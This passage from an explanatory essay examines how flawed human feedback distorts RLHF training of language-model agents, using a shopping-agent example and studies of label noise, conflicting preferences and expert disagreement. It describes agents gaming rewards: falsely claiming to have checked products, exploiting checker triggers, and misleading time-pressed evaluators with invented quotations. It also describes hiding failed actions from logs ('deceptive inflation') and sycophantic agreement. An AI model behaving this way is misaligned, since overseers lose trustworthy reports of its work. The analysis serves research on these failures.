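and the reward model learns r + bf instead of r. Say run A bought the right boots and deserves a reward 1.0 higher than run B, which bought the wrong ones. B ends with a confident summary that teachers value at 1.5. The labels favour A only 38% of the time. With 100 labels the standard error of that share is about 5 points, and with 10,000 it is half a point, so more data only make the reward model surer of the wrong order. Majority voting makes things worse. A panel of five such raters picks the right boots 28% of the time, less often than one rater alone.

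Optimization then increases the error. Claiming to have checked the boots is much easier for the policy than finding waterproof ones, and the claim earns the same bonus on every request. The policy can also write responses that are much longer, or more extreme in tone, than any the teachers saw. It can't exploit teachers' random mistakes in this way, because nothing it does makes them more likely.

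The clearest demonstrations come from training with automatic checkers, where researchers can introduce an error deliberately and observe its effect. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used checkers that wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of arithmetic problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", and stalled at 64.3% when it was an opening "Certainly". When the "python" error occurred only 80% of the time, there was a long delay but no complete collapse. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error.

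Gupta and Joshi attribute this to how much more reward the trigger earned than honest answers did. A model that can solve most of the problems earns less from a trick that works half the time than from answering honestly. By the same reasoning, a habit shared by only half the teachers could still be dangerous if the agent's task is so hard that honest attempts usually fail.

The difference between random and exploitable errors also helps explain why two papers seem to contradict each other. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that noisy rewards mainly affect how fast a model learns, as long as they remain informative. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, with measurable losses at 20–30% noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong reference answers in the second paper came from the model itself,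 so training rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make.

The results of these experiments should apply to language-model agents whenever the agent can produce what the teacher mistakenly rewards. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite tests of 13 leading models in which the rate of exploiting flaws in the scripts that graded their tool use ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Whether agents similarly learn to persuade people depends on what those people can check.

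### Teachers who want different things

Labels can mislead even when every teacher reports a real preference. Suppose the shopping agent has found good boots and can either order them at once (X) or ask first (Y). Sixty percent of customers prefer X by 1 unit of benefit because it saves them a message. The other 40% prefer Y by 5 units because they have little money in the account. On average, Y is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. But if all customers choose the option they prefer, 60% of labels favour X, so the reward model scores X higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the agent learns to order without asking.

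Some inconsistency in customers' choices would help here. If customers choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, those with a mild preference for X pick it only 73% of the time, while those who need Y almost always pick Y. X then gets 44% of the labels, so Y wins. This correction is unreliable, however, because if the majority prefers X by 2 instead of 1, X gets 53% of the labels even though Y is still better on average by 0.8.

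Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the standard the rater applied. They prove that, if every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, which is an output's average chance of beating the others. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant, which greatly harms the minority who need it.

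Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover which output has the higher average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that ordinary training ranks outputs correctly when the deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Ordinary mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but a conflict over whether an agent should ask before paying does not, because the deviations depend on the action.

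Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, where the harmful answer had been elicited by a jailbreak prompt. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases. The rate was 52% for a model trained on the helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both. When the researchers had the combined model predict a range of scores for each answer and used the low end of that range, the best version cut the rate to 13%. That version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard combined model.

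Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit comparisons can lose. Distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. They put benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person prefers A to B with probability σ(s(u_A − u_B)), where a larger s means that people follow their preferences more reliably. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

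$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

on some population, however many people take part. For s = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average benefit. Reliable choosers make the guarantee worse, since their labels contain less information about how strongly they feel.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats in comparisons averaged over the population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that, apart from minor terms, no rule limited to such anonymous comparisons has a lower worst-case distortion. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about s, roughly twice as high. When the policy has to stay close to a reference model, as it does in practice, this distortion can grow exponentially with s.

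Real losses may be far smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. A policy that could serve each group differently reduced this to 1.08.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use a small set of reward models instead of averaging raters' preferences. They train the models so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models that score one answer higher matches the share of raters who preferred it. The set does not show which views tend to be held by the same raters, because infinitely many combinations of opinions produce the same pooled percentages.

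This mathematics should apply directly to agents, because it doesn't depend on whether the output is text or an action such as a purchase. Agents may be even harder to reconcile with a divided public, since a shopping agent must either buy or not buy, while a chat assistant can present both sides in one answer.

### Planting errors in real datasets

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the theory by training two reward models on Anthropic's data with between 0% and 50% of labels swapped at random. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% swaps for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The flip formula predicts halving near 25% for slight preferences. At 10% swaps, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell by less than one percentage point, as the formula predicts, since gaps shrink before the order changes. A developer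 who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss the shrinking gap.

Random errors also worsened a systematic one, the tendency to give longer answers higher rewards. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels with that many errors don't show which answer is better, and the model apparently relied on length instead.

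Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the choices were no better than random, as expected, because the labels carried no information. The reward models' scores for the chosen answers still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A rising reward during training is therefore poor evidence that the outputs are improving.

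The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People also contradict themselves most on close pairs, but they don't get every one wrong, so their mistakes would do less damage than these reversals did.

Several studies have trained policies with DPO on corrupted labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on the length of the answers, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let a formula based on features such as length decide which labels to reverse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped labels at random and had a separate reward model judge the answers. Chowdhury and colleagues trained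 a model to write positive film reviews and scored them with a sentiment classifier. These are results for standard DPO:

| Experiment | Flipped labels | Measure | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 40%, random | Pairs ranked correctly | 63.3% | 57.0% |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 10%, by length | Pairs ranked correctly | 63.3% | 51.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback data | 40%, by features | Pairs ranked correctly | 68.2% | 51.9% |
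| Xu and colleagues, HH Golden data | 10%, by features | Wins against the starting model | 87% | 34% |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | 30%, random | Wins against DPO on clean labels | 50% (parity) | 34.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 40%, random | Average sentiment, 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

In the first experiment, length-dependent flips in 10% of the labels did more harm than random flips in 40%. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's quality.

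Training can also improve a model's answers even when the model ranks pairs of answers poorly. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the model Xu and colleagues trained ranked pairs barely better than chance, but it still won 64% of comparisons against its starting model, down from 67% with clean labels. The judge was another language model, which may be biased by answer length.

A correction for feedback errors works when it assumes the kind of error that is present. Chowdhury and colleagues brought the sentiment score back to 0.99 when they knew the flip rate. When Xu and colleagues tried the same correction on their feature-dependent flips, it ranked only 47.7% of pairs correctly at the 40% flip rate, worse than uncorrected DPO. Their own method, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, reached 70.8%. The test favored this method somewhat, because they generated the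 planted errors with the same type of formula that the method fits.

All of these language models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, produced single pieces of text and used no tools. The ranking of error types should still hold for agents because it follows from the arithmetic, but the percentages probably won't. Teachers can overlook more in a long run, and if the error rate rises with run length, the errors are no longer random.

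### Crowd labels against perfect labels

Errors that researchers add to labels on purpose are only a guess at the mistakes people make. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared real crowd labels with error-free ones on three control tasks, in which a simulated walker had to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority decided the label. A program produced the error-free labels by comparing the clips' true task scores. Each reward model learned from 1,000 pairs over ten rounds of feedback.

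In the first round, when both kinds of teacher judged identical clips, the crowd's label matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Fifty votes remove most random error, so much of the mismatch must have come from ties, which the program never gave, or from different standards. The resulting policies were nevertheless similar, and after that round the crowd's were slightly better. The table gives scores as a share of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved:

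| Task | After round one: crowd / program | Until the last round: crowd / program | After the last round: crowd / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The crowd's labels evidently did not have to agree closely with perfect labels to produce a similar policy. Running had the lowest agreement between labels but the smallest difference between policies after round one. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd's ties helped early on. When two clips both show a walker flailing on the ground, a tie is arguably more informative than a firm preference based on a tiny difference in score.

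Higher agreement among the crowd did not reliably lead to better policies either. Across the tasks, agreement, measured by a version of kappa for many raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, as the crowd-trained policies began to fall behind. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement gave worse policies than training on a random 100 for standing and walking, but a slightly better one for running. Training on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst policies on all three tasks.

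Lin and colleagues, by contrast, improved both reward models and chat policies by keeping only pairs with a large predicted reward gap. They had well over 100,000 text comparisons, so they could discard many and still have enough to train on. Metcalf and colleagues had fewer than 200 usable pairs in that round, and choosing pairs by agreement may have removed variety that the reward model needed.

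The same task score was used to generate the perfect labels and to compare the policies, so the crowd-trained policy lost points wherever the crowd's idea of walking differed from the score's. Its "walk" was actually a run, with both feet off the ground. The early result should carry over to language-model agents when a teacher can easily see which of two attempts is closer to success. The later gap may be a better guide for current agents, because they already handle many tasks competently and their teachers must choose between two attempts that both look nearly right.

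## What non-experts can and cannot judge

When two runs of the shopping agent both look nearly right, they often differ in something the teacher can't see at a glance. A teacher can read the price and delivery date on the screen, but has to know about boots to tell whether a membrane will keep water out. Anyone can check whether the agent described the return policy correctly, but they have to find and read the policy. If the agent paid twice by mistake and left this out of its report, a teacher who sees only the report can't detect the mistake, however much they know or however long they spend.

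### Style in place of correctness

Teachers who can't check an answer's content still have to record a judgment, and the answer's tone is always there to go by. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how far tone misleads people. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some outputs cautious and others authoritative. Crowd workers marked the errors they found. The researchers then checked about 60 outputs in each style themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of outputs marked as containing a factual error:

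| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported errors in cautious outputs at more than half the researchers' rate, but in authoritative outputs at only about a tenth of that rate. A developer who relied on the crowd would have ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. With so few outputs per style, chance could explain some of the variation in the researchers' column, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

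The crowd workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs they checked for seven kinds of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of a lack of knowledge from those of a lack of time.

Raters may also give little weight to the errors they notice. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another give each output an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. First impressions also affected checks that were meant to be separate. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong prompts, raters rightly called them irrelevant but also marked more factual errors, although the answers were as accurate as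 before.

Outputs that seemed more assertive tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because good answers sound more confident, but a reward model trained on such scores could still learn to reward confidence itself. Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. This is only weak evidence that RLHF made it more assertive, since the models differed in many other ways. All of them are now obsolete, and current models make fewer factual errors. The finding about people is more likely to last, because it still takes longer to check a fact than to notice how confident an answer sounds.

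### Crowd workers and specialists on the same comparisons

If missing knowledge causes such mistakes, specialists' labels should differ noticeably from those of non-experts. MultiPref, one of the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues traced the causes of disagreement, can be used to test this. The research institute Ai2 built it to train a system that sends each comparison to either a person or a language model, as Miranda (2024) explains in *Hybrid preferences*. The prompts came from open collections and the raters from the platform Prolific. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the dataset has 10,461 pairs of answers. Two ordinary crowd workers and two specialists, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, judged each pair.

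*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the verdicts of crowd workers and specialists. Each group had only two votes per pair of answers, and the two specialists gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other. The two groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In the other disagreements, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

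Jha considers this a large difference between groups, but random variation could produce most of it. Suppose all four raters come from one population. For every pair, two thirds of that population prefer one answer, a sixth prefer the other and a sixth see a tie. The chance that two raters agree is then

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

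which is almost exactly the specialists' rate. These are the other figures:

| | One population, by calculation | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups agree internally | 25% | 27.6% |
| Of these, different verdicts | 20% | 23.6% |
| Of these, opposite winners | 10% | 9.2% |

Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the match is only approximate, and a modest difference between the groups may remain. Even so, little in these results needs to be explained by expertise. Jha also compared two expert groups, the creators of the MT-Bench benchmark and the specialists they had recruited. On 246 comparable items, they gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

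The better evidence that crowd workers and specialists judge differently comes from three language models that Jha used as judges. All three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the specialists, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the two groups judged alike, the models should not consistently agree more with one of them. Jha could not explain why the models agreed more with the crowd. They may have learned the crowd's preferences from training data that crowd workers labelled, but this is untested.

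Expertise probably made so little difference because of the kind of question annotators were asked. MultiPref's annotators judged which answer was better overall, and Zhang and colleagues traced most of their disagreements to taste and unclear requests, and relatively few to errors. Expertise in a subject doesn't settle how long an answer should be, and specialists could be far better at spotting errors without changing the totals much.

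### Specialists in one part of a task

Agents add a further difficulty, because one task can require several kinds of expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, represent this by adding a reliability term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(k(A,B)\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

Here $k(A,B)$ is how reliably a particular teacher judges a particular pair. At zero, the teacher chooses at random, and the higher the value, the more often the teacher picks the better option. Each teacher's reliability is highest within a specialty and declines outside it. The developer doesn't know these values, and the expertise problem is to choose both the comparisons and the teachers so that the agent performs well.

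Some comparisons require more than one kind of expertise. A mountain guide can judge boots and a fraud investigator can judge whether a shop is trustworthy, but neither is well placed to compare a run that bought excellent boots from a doubtful shop with one that bought mediocre boots from a trustworthy shop. Comparing only runs that differ in one respect avoids this problem, but it can lead to uninformative questions.

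Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested matching comparisons to reliable teachers, using four simulated teachers and two simple control tasks but no language models. When the most reliable teacher for each comparison judged it, instead of a random one, the agent's average final reward rose from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart and from 259 to 890 for making a simulated figure walk. The results for the pole varied widely over the five runs. The algorithm was also given each teacher's true reliability, which a developer would have to estimate, so the experiment shows how much good matching could help but not how to achieve it.

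Uneven reliability can also distort what an agent learns to value. Suppose buying from a real shop instead of a fake one is worth 4 points to the customer, and saving 40 euros is worth 1.5. Teachers compare some options that differ only in shop and others that differ only in price. Their reliability is 1 for prices but 0.25 for shops, because they can't recognize fakes well. If a reward model is trained as though teachers were equally reliable on both, it learns each difference in value multiplied by their actual reliability, which gives 1.5 points for the saving and only 1 for the real shop. The agent then chooses a fake shop that is 40 euros cheaper. The teachers' mistakes are random, but they are concentrated in judgments about shops, so they produce a systematic error that more labels won't remove.

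The formula doesn't cover the mistakes that Hosking and colleagues found. Under the formula, a teacher with positive reliability is more likely to pick the better option than the worse one, but a rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy can be wrong more often than right.

### Errors that take too long to find

The best-known experiment on time pressure used fairly well-qualified people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks, then asked people whether the outputs were correct and paid them more for correct judgments. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes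 to decide whether the answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences that users had recorded on the website Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed in a pilot study that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column covers all outputs:

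| Setting | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setting and 18.3 in the last, while correctness hardly changed. In the first setting, people's overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than random guessing.

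The trained QuALITY model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate functions that were harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator had written. After the models were trained, evaluators used their full three minutes on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they did not put in less effort.

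A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the training half of the experiment. They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task well). They corrected one of the three settings, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. The figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points are therefore not sound estimates of what ordinary RLHF does.

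The experiment is still evidence of how well people judge a model's outputs. The reported bugs are in the training, so they don't obviously affect the judgments people made before it. At that point, evaluators already accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers and 30% of the wrong programs. The results after training also show that a model can produce wrong outputs that time-limited evaluators accept much more often, though it is unclear how readily normal training finds such outputs. On QuALITY, evaluators apparently lacked time more than expertise, because the reference answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

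A later result is consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, well above the rate before training. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This second finding is about the model's language and doesn't show how many people that language would deceive.

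More time doesn't help much if people don't suspect a problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who knew only the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs for training predictive models. One chatbot endorsed whatever misconceptions a student had, and the other corrected them. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The repair tasks were different, so students couldn't directly compare their results. The researchers designed the chatbots to behave this way, so the study doesn't show that training produces such behaviour. But it suggests that these students' ratings would not have rewarded a model for correcting them.

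### When part of the run is hidden

An agent's teacher may lack information that no amount of skill can replace. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns when people see only part of what happened. In their model, a teacher looks at the visible part of a run, considers what might have happened out of sight, and judges the run by its average value over those possibilities. RLHF treats the judgment as if the teacher had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the following value for a run $s$, apart from an added constant:

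$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

$O(s)$ is what the teacher sees of the run, $B$ is the probability the teacher gives to each possible full run $s'$, and $G$ is a run's true value. The formula measures how good a run looks to the teacher, and training will maximize this.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose the shopping agent can similarly try to merge two of a customer's orders, which is worth 5 points if it works and −5 if it fails. The attempt works 40% of the time, so it is worth −1 on average, and the agent should leave the orders alone, which is worth 0. A failed merge produces an error message, but the agent can keep it out of the log. If a teacher who sees no error thinks there is an 80% chance that the merge worked, they will value the run at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. An agent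 that always tries and always hides errors gets 3 points per run from this teacher, so training reinforces that behavior over leaving the orders alone. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

A suspicious teacher creates a different problem. If the teacher thinks a clean log means only a 10% chance of success, the run looks worth −4 and the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. But an easy merge that always works also produces a clean log, so an honest success looks just as bad. If the agent can prove the success with pages of extra records that take up 1 point's worth of the customer's time, the run looks worth 4 and the agent learns to produce the records. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make a good impression.

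Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the teacher sees, any policy that scores best under RLHF but is not truly best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. More labels don't help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited number. Subject knowledge doesn't help either, because the teacher in this model has the right values and lacks only information. Showing the teacher more of the run would help. Developers who know what the teacher believes could also account for those beliefs when calculating the value of each run from the feedback. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true value of every run, up to a constant, but that in other cases several values fit the feedback equally well.

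Real agents may be harder to judge than those in the theory, which assumes that an agent can affect what the teacher sees only by changing the state of the computer or the shop. An agent that writes its own summary can also leave out a failed merge.

### Whether specialists agree

Hiring specialists is an obvious way to supply missing knowledge, but it relies on specialists giving similar answers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people in distress, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm.

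The raters agreed poorly with one another. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses rather than between the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors. Researchers commonly regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, fell to −0.203 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits.

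A constant difference in strictness between psychiatrists can make alpha negative, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that they ranked the responses in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every response a 2 and another gives every response a 4, so they never disagree about which response is better. Their disagreement on each response, measured as the squared difference between their scores, is 4. Two scores drawn at random from the whole set are equal half the time, so the average disagreement between them is 2. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2 = −1.

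One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy.

The damage from such a disagreement depends on how a developer uses the scores. If 3 is the threshold for an acceptable response, the choice of psychiatrist decides almost every case. If a reward model learns from comparisons within each rater's scores, the strict psychiatrist has little influence because those scores are mostly ties. If the developer averages the two psychiatrists' scores, the result is about 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

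Jafari and colleagues emphasize that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Their figures mostly support this, although responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations came marginally first:

| Risk in the response | Average deviation from the mean score, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
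| Punishing behaviour related to ADHD | 0.461 |

The low reliability is a more important finding than the difference between the suicide and ADHD scores, which was unlikely to be due to chance but was only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

Jafari and colleagues conclude from the interviews that the psychiatrists worked from different clinical philosophies. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third emphasized cultural context. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of them said. This explanation fits the dispute about boundaries well, but it is less secure for the harm scores, because the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. The strictest psychiatrist gave the highest harm scores, which could mean that this psychiatrist found the responses either less harmful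 than the others did or more harmful.

The study had only three raters. Each saw every response once, so the study can't show how consistent any of them was over time. All the responses came from capable models, and if most were of similar quality, the intraclass correlation would be low even if the raters differed only slightly. Jafari and colleagues describe the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for it to be repeated with other panels.

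In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians agreed well on the same subject, with a reliability of about 0.77 when they rated how chatbots handled suicide risk. Their rubric had more concrete questions, such as whether the chatbot had established that the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, and whether it had guided the user to human care. The chatbots' performance also varied widely, and agreement is easier to show when good and bad cases are far apart. An automatic judge that agreed closely with the clinicians gave 28% of its ratings as best practice and 22% as high potential for harm. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the rubric caused the higher agreement.

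Still, the contrast fits the rest of the evidence. Specialists should agree most when a question has an answer that their training helps them find, and when they have the information they need. Examples are whether a program handles an empty list correctly and whether a boot's membrane is waterproof. They agree less when they must predict an outcome or decide what purpose a good response should serve. Medicine has both kinds of question. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

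Developers have a growing reason to pay for specialists. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) says that in many cases reward models already judge better than non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. It adds that people with the expertise to judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire. But which judge is better depends on whose answers are used as the standard. For example, a mountain guide's opinion on whether an agent should have asked before paying is only one among many, and a reward model that predicts the guide's answer may be worse at predicting the customers' answers.

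## How the make-up of the teacher group changes the model

Customers also differ in how they rate the agent. Suppose a developer trains the shopping agent on ratings from people in their twenties and then sells it to pensioners. The mismatch matters only if the two groups rate the same runs differently and that difference changes what the trained agent does. The second condition is harder to test because it requires training a separate model for each group.

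### Differences in ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person judged five answers to prompts about gender, some of them openly insulting to women. A small model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes with an instruction to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. Participants rated each answer for five qualities on a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings. All participants rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, so differences in what people like to ask about could not affect the result.

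The researchers then estimated the effect of each background trait while holding the others constant. These seven effects were statistically significant:

| Quality | Groups | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agree, share of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men vs. women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotyped | Men vs. women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives vs. liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
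| Emotionally aware | Black vs. White raters | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitive and open | Conservatives vs. liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive and open | Black vs. White raters | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpful | Aged 51–60 vs. 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues express these odds ratios as percentages, such as men rating answers "18% less toxic", which makes the gap sound larger than it is. If half of the women agree that an answer is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 means that about 45% of the men do, a difference of five percentage points.

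The analysis made 70 comparisons, so chance alone would produce three or four significant results on average at the usual 5% level. But all seven effects had p-values of 0.01 or less, and chance would produce fewer than one result at that level on average, so most of the effects are probably real. The effect for people in their fifties is hard to interpret, because neither people in their forties nor those over 60 differed much from the youngest group. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities.

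Which teacher traits affect the feedback depends on the question. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 crowd workers whether a moderator should treat two social media comments the same way when they differed only in the group they mentioned, such as a religion. Men and women gave almost identical answers (odds ratio 1.01), and White raters did not differ significantly from others. Answers did vary with age, education and politics. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.85 times as high for raters aged 38 or over as for younger raters, and 0.79 times as high for those who had stopped at high school as for those with a bachelor's degree. Political independents differed significantly from Democrats, but Republicans did not.

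Lerner and colleagues also asked the workers to guess how the average American would answer. Older raters were more likely than younger ones to choose unequal treatment in these guesses (odds ratio 1.27), although they were less likely to choose it when giving their own opinions. The guesses of White raters and of LGBTQ+ raters also differed significantly from other people's, though their own opinions had not. A developer who tells raters to speak for the public may therefore get different group effects from one who asks raters what they want themselves.

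In open conversation, age seems to matter most. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chat models by talking to them about topics they chose themselves. All three work for Prolific, which recruits such participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 or over. In the same age groups in Britain, it came second and tenth.

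Some of this movement is noise, because each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model on average, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise alone doesn't easily explain why age stood out, since the groups were of similar size. Part of the reason may be that younger and older people talked about different things.

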